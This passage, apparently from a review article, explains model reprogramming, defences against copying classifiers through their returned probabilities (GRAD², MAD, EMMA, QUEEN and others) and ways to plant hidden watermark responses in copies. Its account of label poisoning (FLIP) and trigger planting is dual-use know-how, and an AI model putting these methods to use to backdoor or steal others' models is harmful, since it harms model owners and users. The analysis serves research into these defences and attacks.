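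The network's original training mattered a great deal for some of these tasks. ResNet-50 scored 94.5% on the gene boundaries when trained on ImageNet and 48.6% with random weights. Yet the best result on film reviews came from an untrained vision transformer. Counting words is nearly enough to tell a positive review from a negative one, so the learned squares may account for most of the accuracy there, whereas the DNA tasks depend on the order of the bases.

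### From attack to adaptation method

Most recent work drops the word "adversarial" and treats the technique as a cheap way to adapt a large model. Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, note that researchers in computer vision also call it "visual prompting". Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, go further and group three techniques that leave a model's weights alone:

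| Technique | What the user adds | Where it goes | How the user finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reprogramming | A pattern or other transformation | The input, or the numerical form of the words | Training |
| Prompt tuning | Extra vectors that need not match any real word | The numerical form of the words, or deeper layers | Training |
| Prompt instruction | Written instructions, examples or marks on an image | The input | Writing it by hand |

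On this view, asking a chatbot to sort emails and surrounding a digit with a pattern that makes an ImageNet classifier identify it are two forms of the same method. The grouping is useful for comparing designs, but it leaves out a difference that matters for security. A chatbot's provider expects customers to give it new tasks, while a photograph classifier's provider does not expect it to read digits. Reprogramming also usually needs a table that maps the model's original labels to answers for the new task.

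Input reprogramming is attractive mainly because it requires learning few values. The frame for counting squares had 264,315 of them, about 1% of the 23.8 million weights in Inception V3. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is why reprogramming has outperformed retraining when examples are scarce, as Tsai, Chen and Ho found with medical images. Other researchers have reprogrammed speech models to classify time series, and language models to forecast time series or fill gaps in protein sequences.

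In a theoretical analysis of very wide networks, Chung and colleagues conclude that better original models should be easier to reprogram. The six networks tested in 2018 fit this only roughly. The three Inception networks were the most accurate on ImageNet and did better than the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on counting squares. But the Inception network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the three was the best at both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

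Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, look instead at the two parts the attacker or user controls, which are the program added to the inputs and the table that renames the network's labels. The program determines which original labels the new inputs can reach. Allowing more choice in either part increases the number of examples needed to learn it, and the two increases add together. Some error remains however many examples there are. If a network gives threes and eights the same label whatever program is added, no table can separate them. Even if the labels differ, a table fixed in advance may assign them wrongly. Ye and colleagues confirmed both effects on synthetic tasks and on networks trained on MNIST.

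## Choosing returned probabilities to direct the copier's training

An owner who wants to steer a copier's training has an easier problem than an attacker who reprograms a trained network. The attacker has to search for one pattern that suits thousands of inputs, and the search can fail. The owner can use a short procedure to find a list of probabilities to return for each query, and Mazeika and colleagues proved that no other list within the same limits does better.

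The procedure needs a network whose weights the owner knows. The owner cannot see the copied model, so in practice it trains a proxy model to stand in for the copy. Assuming at first that the proxy and the copy are identical makes the method easier to follow.

### What the owner can control

The copier's training step on each query is Σ yᵢ ∇ log pᵢ, a mixture of one direction per class. The directions depend on the image and the copy's current weights, so the owner can change only their proportions, by choosing the returned probabilities yᵢ.

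Suppose the owner has picked a target direction *z*, a list with one number for every weight in the network. It wants the copier's step to go as far along *z* as possible. If ỹ is the altered list of probabilities, the owner's problem is to maximise

Σ ỹᵢ cᵢ, where cᵢ = ∇ log pᵢ · z

under three constraints:

- Σ ỹᵢ = 1
- ỹᵢ ≥ 0 for every class
- Σ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

The first two ensure the customer receives a valid list of probabilities. The third is the perturbation budget, which limits the total change across all classes. It must be below 2, the largest possible total difference between two lists of probabilities.

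The score of class *i*, cᵢ, is how far the step moves along *z* per unit of probability on that class. Mazeika and colleagues put the directions into a matrix *G*, with a row for each class and a column for each weight, so the vector of scores is *Gz*.

In the bird example, an owner who wanted the copy to favour "gull" could set *z* to (0, 0, 1). The scores are then the last entries of the three directions: −0.3 for sparrow, −0.3 for finch and 0.7 for gull. The true answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 changes the copy's gull score by −0.2, while the altered answer of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 changes it by −0.1. Training on the altered answer still makes the copy less likely to answer "gull" for this photograph, but only half as fast.

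The average of the scores, weighted by the copied model's own probabilities, is always zero, so some scores are positive and some are negative unless all are zero. The owner can therefore nearly always gain something by moving probability from one class to another.

### Finding the best list

The probabilities must add up to one, so whatever the owner adds to some classes it must take from others. The budget counts both changes, which means the owner can move at most ε/2. It proceeds as follows:

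1. It ranks the classes by score.
2. It adds ε/2 to the class with the highest score, or as much as brings that class to 1.
3. It takes the same amount from the class with the lowest score. If that class runs out, it continues with the next lowest, until the list adds up to one again.

Suppose there are four classes and ε is 0.4, so the owner can move 0.2:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
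|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | −0.3 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| True probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After adding 0.20 to C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| After taking 0.02 from D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| After taking 0.18 from B | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 |

The step's movement along *z* rises from 0.43 to 0.904. Class A is still the prediction, so a customer who only wants the winning class sees no change, but one who uses the full list gets a probability for C that is more than three times the original model's estimate.

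The constraints do not guarantee that the top class stays the same. With ε at 1.0, the same procedure would return 0.42, 0, 0.58 and 0, changing the prediction to C. The top class is certain to stay the same only if it leads every other class by more than ε, since the owner might take ε/2 from it and give ε/2 to another class.

The greedy list is optimal because any other permitted list can be improved. If some of the added probability went to a class other than the highest-scoring one, moving it to the highest-scoring class would raise the total without using more of the budget. If some of the removed probability came from one class while a lower-scoring class still had some left, taking it from the lower-scoring class instead would also raise the total. Repeating these swaps and using up any unspent budget leads to the greedy list. Mazeika and colleagues prove the result by induction, since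 emptying the lowest-scoring class leaves the same problem with one class fewer.

Sorting the scores is the slowest part, so the running time is O(n log n) for *n* classes, and doubling the number of classes slightly more than doubles the work. The task is a linear program, so standard software can also solve it, but Mazeika and colleagues estimate that with tens of thousands of classes, the software could need more than 10 gigabytes just to store the constraints for one query.

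### Getting all the scores at once

The sorting takes little computation, but calculating the scores could take a lot. A network produces an answer in a forward pass, from input to output. Finding a gradient requires a backward pass, which traces a single number, such as the loss, back through the same operations. Each row of *G* is a separate gradient with an entry for every weight, so filling in the table takes one backward pass per class. For a model with 200 classes, that would mean 200 backward passes per query.

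The owner does not need the table, however, only the *n* scores. Mazeika and colleagues obtain them by double backpropagation:

1. The software computes the copier's step for some list ỹ in an ordinary backward pass, and keeps a record of every operation.
2. It multiplies the step by *z*, entry by entry, and adds up the results. This gives a single number, which equals Σ ỹᵢ cᵢ.
3. It makes a second backward pass through the recorded operations, to find how fast that number would change with each ỹᵢ.

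The number changes with ỹᵢ at the rate cᵢ, so the second pass gives every score. In symbols, with θ for the network's weights,

Gz = −∇_ỹ [ z · ∇_θ H(ỹ, p) ]

where *H* is the cross-entropy loss. Mazeika and colleagues put the extra cost at about three forward passes, however many classes there are.

This was a clear advance on MAD ("maximising angular deviation"), a prediction-poisoning defence that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2020. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe MAD in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019). The owner returns a weighted average of the true list and a poisoned one, chosen to turn the copier's step as far as possible from its original direction. MAD has no target direction, and it finds the poisoned list by a heuristic that needs the whole of *G*.

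Mazeika and colleagues timed both defences on the same type of graphics processor:

| Original model | Classes | MAD, seconds per query | Gradient redirection, seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Bird species (CUB200) | 200 | 2.66 | 0.42 |

Gradient redirection was 3.75 to 6.3 times as fast, and its advantage grew with the number of classes. But the gain was smaller than expected from the number of passes. The two CIFAR tasks used the same network design, so double backpropagation should take about as long for 100 classes as for 10, yet the time rose sevenfold. Mazeika and colleagues do not explain why. Customers of many services would also notice a delay of 0.42 seconds.

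### Making copies worse

Mazeika and colleagues first used gradient redirection to lower the accuracy of copies, in a defence called GRAD². They presented it as an alternative to withholding probabilities. At the time, OpenAI's language-model service returned only about 2% of its probabilities, and AI21's only about 0.03%.

The owner has to decide which direction would do the most damage. One option is the exact opposite of the copier's true step. With this target, gradient redirection disturbed individual steps more than MAD did, even when measured by the angle that MAD tries to maximise. But the target changes with every query, so the owner might push a weight up on one image and down on the next, and the two changes would cancel.

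GRAD² therefore uses the same target for every query, a list of ones, which means the owner tries to increase every weight in the network. This target has no particular meaning for the task. Mazeika and colleagues chose it as the simplest fixed direction. The owner could always return the true probabilities, so the best altered list moves the step at least as far along *z* as the true list would. Because *z* is fixed, these gains add up over thousands of queries, provided that changes calculated on the proxy model affect the copy similarly. The researchers found that the all-ones direction did substantially more damage than the opposite direction.

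The experiments tested GRAD² on three tasks, with query sets that were either related or unrelated to the owner's training data. The owner trained its proxy model on the copier's queries. It received them all in one batch before the copier began training, and it knew which queries came from the copier, which would rarely be true of a real service.

One of the rival defences was Kariyappa and Qureshi's Adaptive Misinformation. A detector flags queries that look unrelated to the owner's task, and the owner mixes the answers to those queries with the output of a second network trained to give wrong answers. The table shows the copy's error when each defence raised the error of the owner's model by one percentage point.

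| Original model and queries | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 9.0% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 10.2% | 12.7% | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, related | 35.5% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 44.5% | 47.6% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| Bird species, related | 40.3% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 54.1% |
| Bird species, unrelated | 41.3% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 57.9% |

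GRAD² came first in five of the six rows, but by less than half a point in two of them. Adaptive Misinformation was clearly better at protecting the bird classifier from unrelated queries, which its detector is designed to catch. It also did better against related bird queries when the owner accepted a larger loss. At five points, the copy's error was 66.8%, compared with 60.7% under GRAD². GRAD²'s lead over MAD is partly due to MAD's use of an untrained proxy model.

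With related queries on CIFAR-10, GRAD² still left the copier with a model that was right 83.6% of the time, while the owner's accuracy fell from 94% to 93%. Both defences also gave little protection unless the owner changed its probabilities substantially. With GRAD², an average total change of 0.1 per answer raised the copy's error on CIFAR-10 only from 9.0% to 9.5%. The error was 10.1% at 0.2 and 15.5% at 0.5, so the 16.4% in the table probably required an average change of more than 0.5, which is a quarter of the maximum. MAD needed still larger changes, since a change of 0.5 produced an error of only 9.5%.

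### An independent comparison

Mazeika and colleagues released their code, altered probabilities and trained models. In 2024, Wu, Fu and colleagues compared GRAD² with other defences in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*. They used the same three tasks and query sets, but they used a different network for the two CIFAR tasks and trained for twice as long.

Their results were less favourable. With related queries on CIFAR-10 and a one-point loss for the owner, GRAD² reduced the copy's accuracy from 91.8% to 87.3%, a drop of 4.5 points compared with 7.4 in the original experiments. GRAD² beat MAD in nine of the 18 combinations of task, query set and owner's loss, and did worse in the other nine. On the bird task, it did worse than mixing a random wrong class into each answer, at every level of loss and with both query sets.

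The comparison also casts doubt on the all-ones direction. Wu and colleagues tested gradient redirection with the opposite direction too, and it did more damage than the all-ones version in 13 of the 18 cases. Coordinated changes do add up along *z*, but this does not show that they harm a network more than less consistent changes would, and these results suggest that they often do not.

Wu and colleagues' own defence, EMMA, did best in 17 of the 18 cases. The owner multiplies each list of probabilities by a fixed table that shifts some of each class's probability to other classes. On CIFAR-10 with related queries and a one-point loss, EMMA reduced the copy's accuracy to 84.1%. It adds almost no delay because the owner does all the optimisation beforehand.

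But Wu and colleagues measured the harm to the owner only by lost accuracy, which favours defences that keep the winning class and distort everything else. In one CIFAR-10 version of EMMA, the table moved 77% of the probability to other classes. A class with a true probability of 1 would be returned with a probability of about 0.23, a total change of roughly 1.5. Mazeika and colleagues had left results out of their tables when the average change exceeded 1.0, reasoning that such answers are of little use to customers. EMMA is therefore a better choice for an owner whose customers need only the winning class, but such an owner could also return that class alone.

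### Copiers who work around the changes

A copier who suspects that the probabilities are false can discard them and train only on the winning class. In the four-class example, this would completely undo the owner's work, because A wins in both the true list and the altered one. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-ADD* that defences which alter every answer but preserve the winning class offer almost no protection against copiers who use only that class.

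Mazeika and colleagues tested this countermeasure against GRAD² on the two CIFAR tasks, with unrelated queries. The copier started with a higher error, because the winning class carries less information than the full list, but its error grew more slowly as the owner increased the budget. In most settings the copier did worse than if it had used the altered probabilities. GRAD² sometimes changes the winning class, so discarding the rest of the list does not remove all the interference.

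Even when the countermeasure works, the copy is less accurate than it would be without a defence. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) copied a classifier of 256 kinds of object. MAD protected the classifier with a budget of 1.0 and left the winning class unchanged. The copy reached 66.2% accuracy when trained on the altered probabilities, 72.5% when trained on only the winning class, and 83.0% when there was no defence. MAD had in effect denied the copier the probabilities while still giving honest customers approximate ones.

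Tang and colleagues also considered a copier who knows how the defence works and tries to reconstruct the true list. In one attack, the copier trains small models, applies the defence to their answers, and then trains another network to turn the altered lists back into true ones. Against a bird classifier defended by MAD, this raised the copy's accuracy from 49.9% to 60.9%, compared with 71.3% when the original had no defence. In a second attack, the copier looks up which true lists could have led to the altered one and averages them. This raised the copy's accuracy to 71.2%, almost the same as with no defence.

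A real copier could not match the second result. To keep the search manageable, Tang and colleagues considered only candidates close to the true list, which a real copier would not have. The first attack does not use the true lists, and it still recovered half of the lost accuracy.

Tang and colleagues did not test GRAD², but it has a similar weakness. Suppose a copier knew the scores and the budget in the four-class example and received 0.70, 0.02, 0.28 and 0 for A, B, C and D. It could subtract 0.20 from C to get the true 0.08. It could also tell that A had lost nothing, because B has a lower score and still had some probability left. The only unknown would be how the remaining 0.22 was divided between B and D. In practice, the copier would have to guess the owner's proxy model to estimate the scores. That may not be very difficult, since GRAD² requires the owner to train the proxy on the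 copier's own queries.

Tang and colleagues' stronger defence avoids the problem by grouping similar lists of probabilities and returning the same list for the whole group, so the copier cannot tell which member was the true one. No attack they tried on the bird classifier got above 55.6%. None of the defences achieved much on CIFAR-10, because with only ten classes the winning class is almost enough to train on. The best copy reached 85.4% under the strongest defence and 87.9% with none.

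### Altering answers only for suspects

GRAD² alters every customer's answers. Several later defences make much larger changes but try to confine them to copiers. *QUEEN* (2024) describes a system that tracks how thoroughly a customer's queries have covered each class. Once the coverage passes a threshold, the owner tries to reverse the copier's steps by returning

ỹ = 2p − y

where *p* is the average answer of several proxy models. In terms of a copy's scores, the gradient is *p* − *y*, and putting ỹ in place of *y* turns it into *y* − *p*, its exact opposite. For the bird photograph, the formula gives −0.1 for sparrow, 0.6 for finch and 0.5 for gull. A probability can't be negative, so the owner returns the valid list closest in direction, about 0, 0.55 and 0.45. The total change is 1.4, and the answer is now "finch". No service could treat all its customers this way.

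Mei and colleagues' D-ADD needs no gradients. It compares an account's last few dozen queries with the owner's training data and returns random answers if the two look too different. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained using unrelated queries reached 12.4% accuracy, little better than guessing, compared with 87.1% without the defense. The original model's accuracy on its test images did not change.

These results depend on the copier's images differing from those of honest customers, but Mazeika and colleagues designed GRAD² for copiers whose queries look like ordinary use. Mei and colleagues reply that someone with enough images like those of honest customers could train a comparable model without copying. Their own figures suggest that copying could still help someone with fewer images. A copier with 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the usual training set, could reach 70.5% by sending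 only those, and the detector would be unlikely to react.

GRAD² has not become a standard point of comparison. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) includes MAD, ModelGuard and QUEEN in its CIFAR-10 comparison of defences, but not GRAD². The success of a defence for language models can also depend on the copier's methods. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports that one defence suppressed copying by one training method but had little effect on copying by two other methods.

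## Making a copied model predict a chosen class on a secret input

GRAD² makes a copy less accurate but does not help anyone recognise it. To make a copy recognisable, the owner can use the same procedure with a different target direction. The owner picks a watermark pair, such as a photograph of a cat and the class "ship", and alters the model's answers so that a copy trained on them will classify that photograph as a ship. The owner never releases the photograph and the copier never submits it, so the owner can influence how the copy classifies it only through answers about other images. This can work because each training step changes weights that the copy uses for every image.

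### The direction that teaches the secret answer

Two inputs now matter, so let f(x) be the copied model's list of probabilities for an input *x*, and let x_w be the secret input. The list y_w gives the chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. If the owner could train the copy on the watermark pair directly, the gradient step would be

z = −∇H(y_w, f(x_w))

Mazeika and colleagues use this step as the target direction. With "ship" as the chosen class, the loss is simply −log f(x_w)_ship, so

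z = ∇ log f(x_w)_ship

The copy's log-probability of "ship" for the secret photograph rises fastest in this direction. Calculating *z* takes one forward and one backward pass, and the same *z* can be used for every query until the copy's weights change.

The score of class *i* for a query *x* is now

cᵢ = ∇ log f(x)ᵢ · ∇ log f(x_w)_ship

A class gets a high score if training the model to predict that class for the query also makes it more likely to predict "ship" for the secret photograph. The score is negative if this training makes "ship" less likely.

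If the copier takes a small step of size η on the returned list ỹ, the log-probability of "ship" for the secret photograph changes by about

η Σ ỹᵢ cᵢ

The greedy algorithm maximises this sum, so it finds the list that strengthens the watermark most within the budget. This is guaranteed only for one small step, because *z* and the scores change as the weights change. The answers that are best for each step may not be best for the copier's training as a whole.

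### An illustration with a linear model

A linear softmax model, whose raw class scores are weighted sums of the input values, is far simpler than the networks in the 2022 experiments, but it shows what each cᵢ depends on. Working out the gradients gives

cᵢ = s × (tᵢ − f(x_w)ᵢ + K)

Here tᵢ is 1 for "ship" and 0 for the other classes. The similarity *s* is x · x_w, which multiplies the query and the secret input value by value and adds up the products. *K* is the same for every class, so it does not affect the ranking.

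Suppose *s* is 0.5, the perturbation budget ε is 0.2, and the copy still sees the secret photograph as a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's probability for the secret photograph | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Score for the query, leaving out *K* | −0.40 | −0.075 | 0.475 |
| True probability for the query | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Returned probability for the query | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The owner moves 0.1 from "cat", which has the lowest score, to "ship", which has the highest. The query still counts as a cat.

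If the copy already gave the true probabilities for this query, training on the unaltered answer would not change its weights, but training on the altered answer does. A step of size one lowers the copy's raw score for "cat" on the secret photograph by 0.05 and raises its raw score for "ship" by 0.05. The probability of "ship" rises from 0.05 to about 0.055. After 28 changes of this size, "ship" would overtake "cat". These changes would have to come from many different queries, because the effect of any one query shrinks as the copy learns the altered answer.

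If the similarity is negative, the ranking reverses and the owner returns 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Teaching the copy that this query is *not* a ship then makes it more likely to classify the secret photograph as a ship. If the similarity is zero, no answer to the query helps the owner change that prediction.

The size of the similarity does not affect the returned list, because the greedy algorithm uses only the ranking. A query with a similarity of 0.01 gets the same altered answer as one with 0.5, although it has only a fiftieth of the effect on the copied model's prediction for the secret photograph. An owner could avoid much of the distortion in customers' answers by altering only those with the largest effect, but the 2022 method uses the full budget on every query.

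In a deep network, the same formula holds for the last layer's weights, with the features that the earlier layers compute replacing the pixels. In many networks these features are never negative, so the last layer's part of the score always favours adding probability to "ship". The earlier layers add their own terms to the score.

### Spillover onto other images

In the linear model, a training step on one query changes the raw scores of any image x′ by

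(ỹ − f(x)) × (x · x′)

The copy therefore cannot learn to classify the secret photograph as a ship without changing its prediction for a nearly identical one. Its predictions for other cat photographs will also shift toward "ship", roughly in proportion to their similarity to the secret one. A deep network has more freedom to treat the secret photograph as an exception, but the method does not encourage this. The direction *z* rewards a higher probability of "ship" for one image and does not penalize changes to predictions for other images, so only the budget limits those changes.

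The altered answers to the copier's queries carry the watermark, so some spillover onto the copier's images is unavoidable. If there is too much, the copier might notice that the model mistakes cats for ships, and the secret photograph would no longer stand out from other cats in an ownership test.

The best secret input is probably a photograph similar enough to many of the copier's queries that their answers together shift the copy's prediction towards the chosen class, but not so similar to any one query that its answer alone determines the prediction. If the photograph closely resembles one query, a copy that has learned the answers well will give similar probabilities for both. In the example, it would give the secret photograph a probability of about 0.2 for "ship", which is not enough to change the prediction. If the photograph resembles none of the queries, their answers have little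 effect on the copy's prediction for it.

### The 2022 experiment

Mazeika and colleagues tested the watermark on the two CIFAR tasks, with copiers whose queries did not resemble the owner's training data. The copier sent CIFAR-100 images to copy the CIFAR-10 classifier, and CIFAR-10 images to copy the CIFAR-100 classifier. It trained each copy from scratch, using the same network design as the original, in 50 passes through the data.

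Each copied model received one watermark pair, made up of a random secret image from the owner's test set and a randomly chosen class. Mazeika and colleagues repeated every experiment with three different pairs, averaged the results, and tried several perturbation budgets. After training, they recorded the probability that the copy gave to the chosen class for the secret image.

They compared this figure with two others:

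- **The chosen class on random test images.** A high value would mean that the copy had become readier to give this answer to everything.
- **A random class on random test images.** Each list of probabilities adds up to one, so this average has to be close to 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred.

The probability on the watermark pair was higher than both. Mazeika and colleagues call it "abnormally high" and conclude that gradient redirection can reprogram a copy to predict a desired class on a hidden image.

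The comparison rules out a general bias towards the chosen class, but it is a weak test for spillover to similar images. Cats make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so if the copy's probability of "ship" rose by 0.3 for every cat, the average over random test images would rise by only 0.03. Comparing the secret image with other images of its class, or with its closest neighbours, would have been more informative.

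The paper reports average probabilities, not success rates. An average over three pairs can be high even if one of them failed, and an owner who sees only a suspect model's top class needs the chosen class to rank first. The paper also does not mention excluding the secret image's true class from the random choice. On CIFAR-10, a random class would be the true one a tenth of the time, and even a copy without a watermark would then give it a high probability.

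A more serious limitation is that the owner in this experiment had full access to the copied model. The owner used the copy's weights to calculate *z* and updated *z* after every training step, so it could in effect keep revising its answers as the copy trained. A real service could not do this, because a copier would record one answer for each image and reuse it in all 50 passes.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that these were "ideal conditions". But in their related-work section, they write that gradient redirection with strong proxy models "enables black-box reprogramming of the adversary", meaning reprogramming without access to the copy. They report no experiment showing this for watermarks.

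Mazeika and colleagues also left out several tests that an owner would want. They did not run an ownership test on marked and unmarked models, or try to remove the watermark by training the copy further. They did not put several watermark pairs into one copy, which an owner would need because a single match proves little. They did not test copiers whose queries resemble the owner's data, although they consider these copiers more dangerous.

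### Replacing the copy with a proxy model

Without access to the copy, the owner would have to calculate both *z* and the scores on a proxy model. Mazeika and colleagues did study proxies in detail, but with the all-ones direction of GRAD². They measured how well the owner's changes carried over by calculating

transfer = average of [cos(step on ỹ, z) − cos(step on y, z)]

over all the copier's queries. The owner chooses ỹ using the proxy, but the steps are those of the actual copy. The cosine is 1 when a step points exactly along *z*, 0 when it is at right angles to *z*, and −1 when it points the opposite way. A positive result means that the altered answers turned the copy's steps towards the target.

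They trained proxies on either the copier's queries or the owner's own training data, stopped them after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 passes, and tested each one against three separately trained copies. Proxies trained on the copier's queries transferred best, and those with random weights transferred very poorly. Proxies with little training matched the copy better early in its training, while those with more training matched it better later. A proxy stopped after ten passes usually reduced the copy's accuracy the most.

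That last result may not hold for watermarks. Damage early in training can lower a copy's final accuracy, but a watermark must still be present when training ends, and later steps could erase a watermark learned early. An owner might therefore do better with a proxy that resembles a nearly finished copy, or with several proxies at different stages of training.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the altered answers they had calculated on a Wide ResNet proxy to train a copy with a different design, VGG-16, which is an older type of convolutional network. GRAD² remained almost as effective.

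These results make a watermark without full access more plausible, but they measure lost accuracy, which a defence can cause by disturbing the copy in almost any way. For a watermark, thousands of small changes must add up to make the copy predict one particular class for one particular image. If the proxy often ranks the classes wrongly, those changes will partly cancel out.

The watermark might transfer better than the all-ones direction in one respect. Two networks have no obvious reason to agree on whether a step increases the sum of their weights. But whether training a network to label one picture a ship makes it more likely to label another picture a ship depends partly on the pictures, so two networks trained on the same answers might well agree on this even if their weights are quite different.

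GRAD² also kept working against copiers who trained only on the winning class, but a watermark might not. Such a copier would learn nothing from the cat example, so the watermark could come only from queries where altering the answer changes the winning class. There may be few of these at small budgets.

### Planting a response in a copy the owner cannot see

Later researchers have taught hidden responses to networks they had no access to, but with methods other than the 2022 watermark. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites gradient redirection as a way to disrupt a copier's training, but gradient redirection's watermark is not among the four it compares with its own.

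Planting the response in the original model does not reliably transfer it to a copy. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, trained a teacher to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appeared in an image. The teacher did so 99.9% of the time, but a student trained on its answers to clean images did so only 0.2% of the time. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar failure. Copiers trained new models on the top classes predicted by a watermarked original, and in every configuration the copies matched the secret answers no more often than chance. The ordinary answers evidently carried no usable information about the secret ones.

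Jha and colleagues then showed that carefully chosen labels can carry the response. They took the role of an attacker who labels images for a developer and wants trucks with a faint wave pattern to come out as "deer". The method, called FLIP, works as follows:

1. The attacker trains an "expert" model on images that include patterned trucks with the label "deer", and saves its weights at many points.
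2. From each saved point, the attacker compares a training step on the patterned images with a step on clean images only.
3. The attacker adjusts the labels of the clean images to bring the two steps as close together as possible.
4. The attacker picks the images for which the adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class, and changes only those labels.

Like gradient redirection, FLIP uses labels to steer another network's training. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels made the pattern work 99.4% of the time and lowered the accuracy of the developer's network from 92.4% to 90.7%. The attacker did not know the starting weights or the order of the training images.

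FLIP also worked when the expert and the developer's network had different designs. With 1,500 changed labels, an expert with one ResNet design produced a 98.0% success rate on a network with another. On a VGG network, the rate was 63.0% with a ResNet expert and 69.5% with a VGG expert, so most of the lower success rate was due to the VGG network rather than the mismatch. Labels based on an expert with random weights had little effect. Random proxies also performed poorly in the 2022 paper.

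But the attacker in these experiments had the training images and could adjust all their labels together. Jha and colleagues found that success depended more on knowing these images than on knowing the network's design. A service has to answer each of a copier's queries before it receives the next.

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) assumes conditions closer to those of a real service. The model's owner prepares before any copying starts, without knowing the copier's queries or network. The owner replaces the last layer of the original model and then repeats three steps 30 times. The owner trains a proxy model on the new layer's answers, adjusts a small coloured patch until the proxy gives a chosen class to images containing it, and trains the new layer to do the same while still classifying ordinary images correctly.

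The owner used a small ResNet-18 as its proxy, with 5,000 images from a public set of captioned images. The copier trained a ResNet-34 on the original model's answers to 30,000 ImageNet images. Across four tasks, the patch made the copies predict the chosen class in 59% to 86% of attempts. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 85.7%, compared with 0.9% for a copy of an unprotected model. With other network designs, the rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 51.7% to 97.2%. When the extraction attack used only the winning class from each answer, the rates were 79% to 92%.

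HoneypotNet is good evidence that an owner can use returned probabilities to plant a hidden response in a network it has never seen. In this method, however, the owner has a great advantage because it can design the patch. Wang and colleagues looked for a pattern to which networks are already vulnerable, then strengthened the reaction. In Mazeika and colleagues' work, the owner instead starts with an arbitrary photograph and an arbitrary class.

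### Photographs, noise and unfamiliar networks

The type of secret input can make a large difference. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested one of the methods closest to the 2022 watermark. The owner of a published image set wants to recognise models that others train on it, so the owner slightly alters 0.1% of the images to line up their gradients with the gradient of a secret input and its chosen class. The target direction is the same as in the 2022 paper, but the owner changes images instead of returned probabilities.

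Bouaziz and colleagues used ten secret pairs and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They calculated the changes on a network of their own and then trained new networks of the same design from scratch:

| Secret input | Chosen class came first | Chosen class was in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10.0% | 87.5% |
| Photographs from the test set | 0% | 27.5% |

By chance, the chosen class would be in the top ten only 1% of the time. The photographs therefore picked up a signal without access to the new networks, but the chosen class never came first. Noise may have worked better because it does not clearly belong to any class, whereas a photograph contains strong evidence for its true class, which the watermark has to overcome. If the same applies to altered probabilities, Mazeika and colleagues chose a difficult kind of secret input, and an owner might do better with an artificial one.

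The signal was much weaker when the networks were of different types. When one was a vision transformer and the other a ResNet, the chosen class was in the top ten for only 7.5% to 12.5% of the pairs. For pairs within the same family, the figure ranged from 10% to 62.5%. These tests also used different random distortions of the training images, which made them harder. Given these figures, the VGG-16 result from 2022 may not extend to other types of network, since VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet proxy are both convolutional. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests mismatched proxies for a related method on language models.

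### Using spillover to carry the watermark

Neural Honeytrace does without a proxy. The owner starts with a set of secret images, each made by joining parts of ordinary ones, and a target class. For every query, it measures how close the features in the original model's last layer are to those of the secret images. This gives a similarity *s* between 0 and 1. The owner then mixes the query's raw scores with those of a real example of the target class:

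returned scores = (1 − s^α) × original scores + s^α × target scores

The exponent α is greater than 1, so the answer changes very little unless the query is quite similar to the secret images. A copy that learns this relationship should extend it to the secret images, although it has never seen them. Xu and colleagues built the method on an earlier observation about planted responses, that clean images resembling the secret ones also get a higher probability of the target class. Similarity has much the same role in the linear illustration, but Neural Honeytrace makes larger changes to more similar queries, while gradient redirection treats all queries alike.

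Xu and colleagues also dealt with copiers who keep only the winning class. They argue that such a copier receives just enough information to learn the task, so the owner can add a watermark only by making some answers wrong. In their method, the owner therefore replaces the winning class with the target class at random, more often when the query is more similar to the secret images. A copy can learn this pattern from thousands of answers, though no single answer reveals it.

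On CIFAR-10, the copy assigned the target class to 65.0% of the secret images when it trained on full probabilities and to 47.8% when it trained on winning classes. With different designs for the original and the copy, the rate under ordinary copying ranged from 47.6% to 77.8%. Pruning, a removal method that deletes suspicious parts of a network, had little effect.

These results required large changes to the answers. A copy of the bird classifier reached only 42.6% accuracy, while copies under the four other watermarks reached about 74%. The owner's model was still 80.1% accurate on the owner's test images, compared with about 82% under the other watermarks. The answers must therefore have been much less reliable for unfamiliar images than for images like the owner's, which might affect honest customers with unusual pictures.

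The method was weaker against copiers who had images like the owner's. When the copier queried the CIFAR-10 classifier with the images it was trained on, the rate fell from 65.0% to 29.2%. One likely reason is that Neural Honeytrace makes smaller changes when the original model is very confident, as it usually is on such images. Gradient redirection has no such rule, but these images could still weaken its watermark because more of the copier's queries would be close to the secret image.

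## Two other ways to watermark a copied classifier

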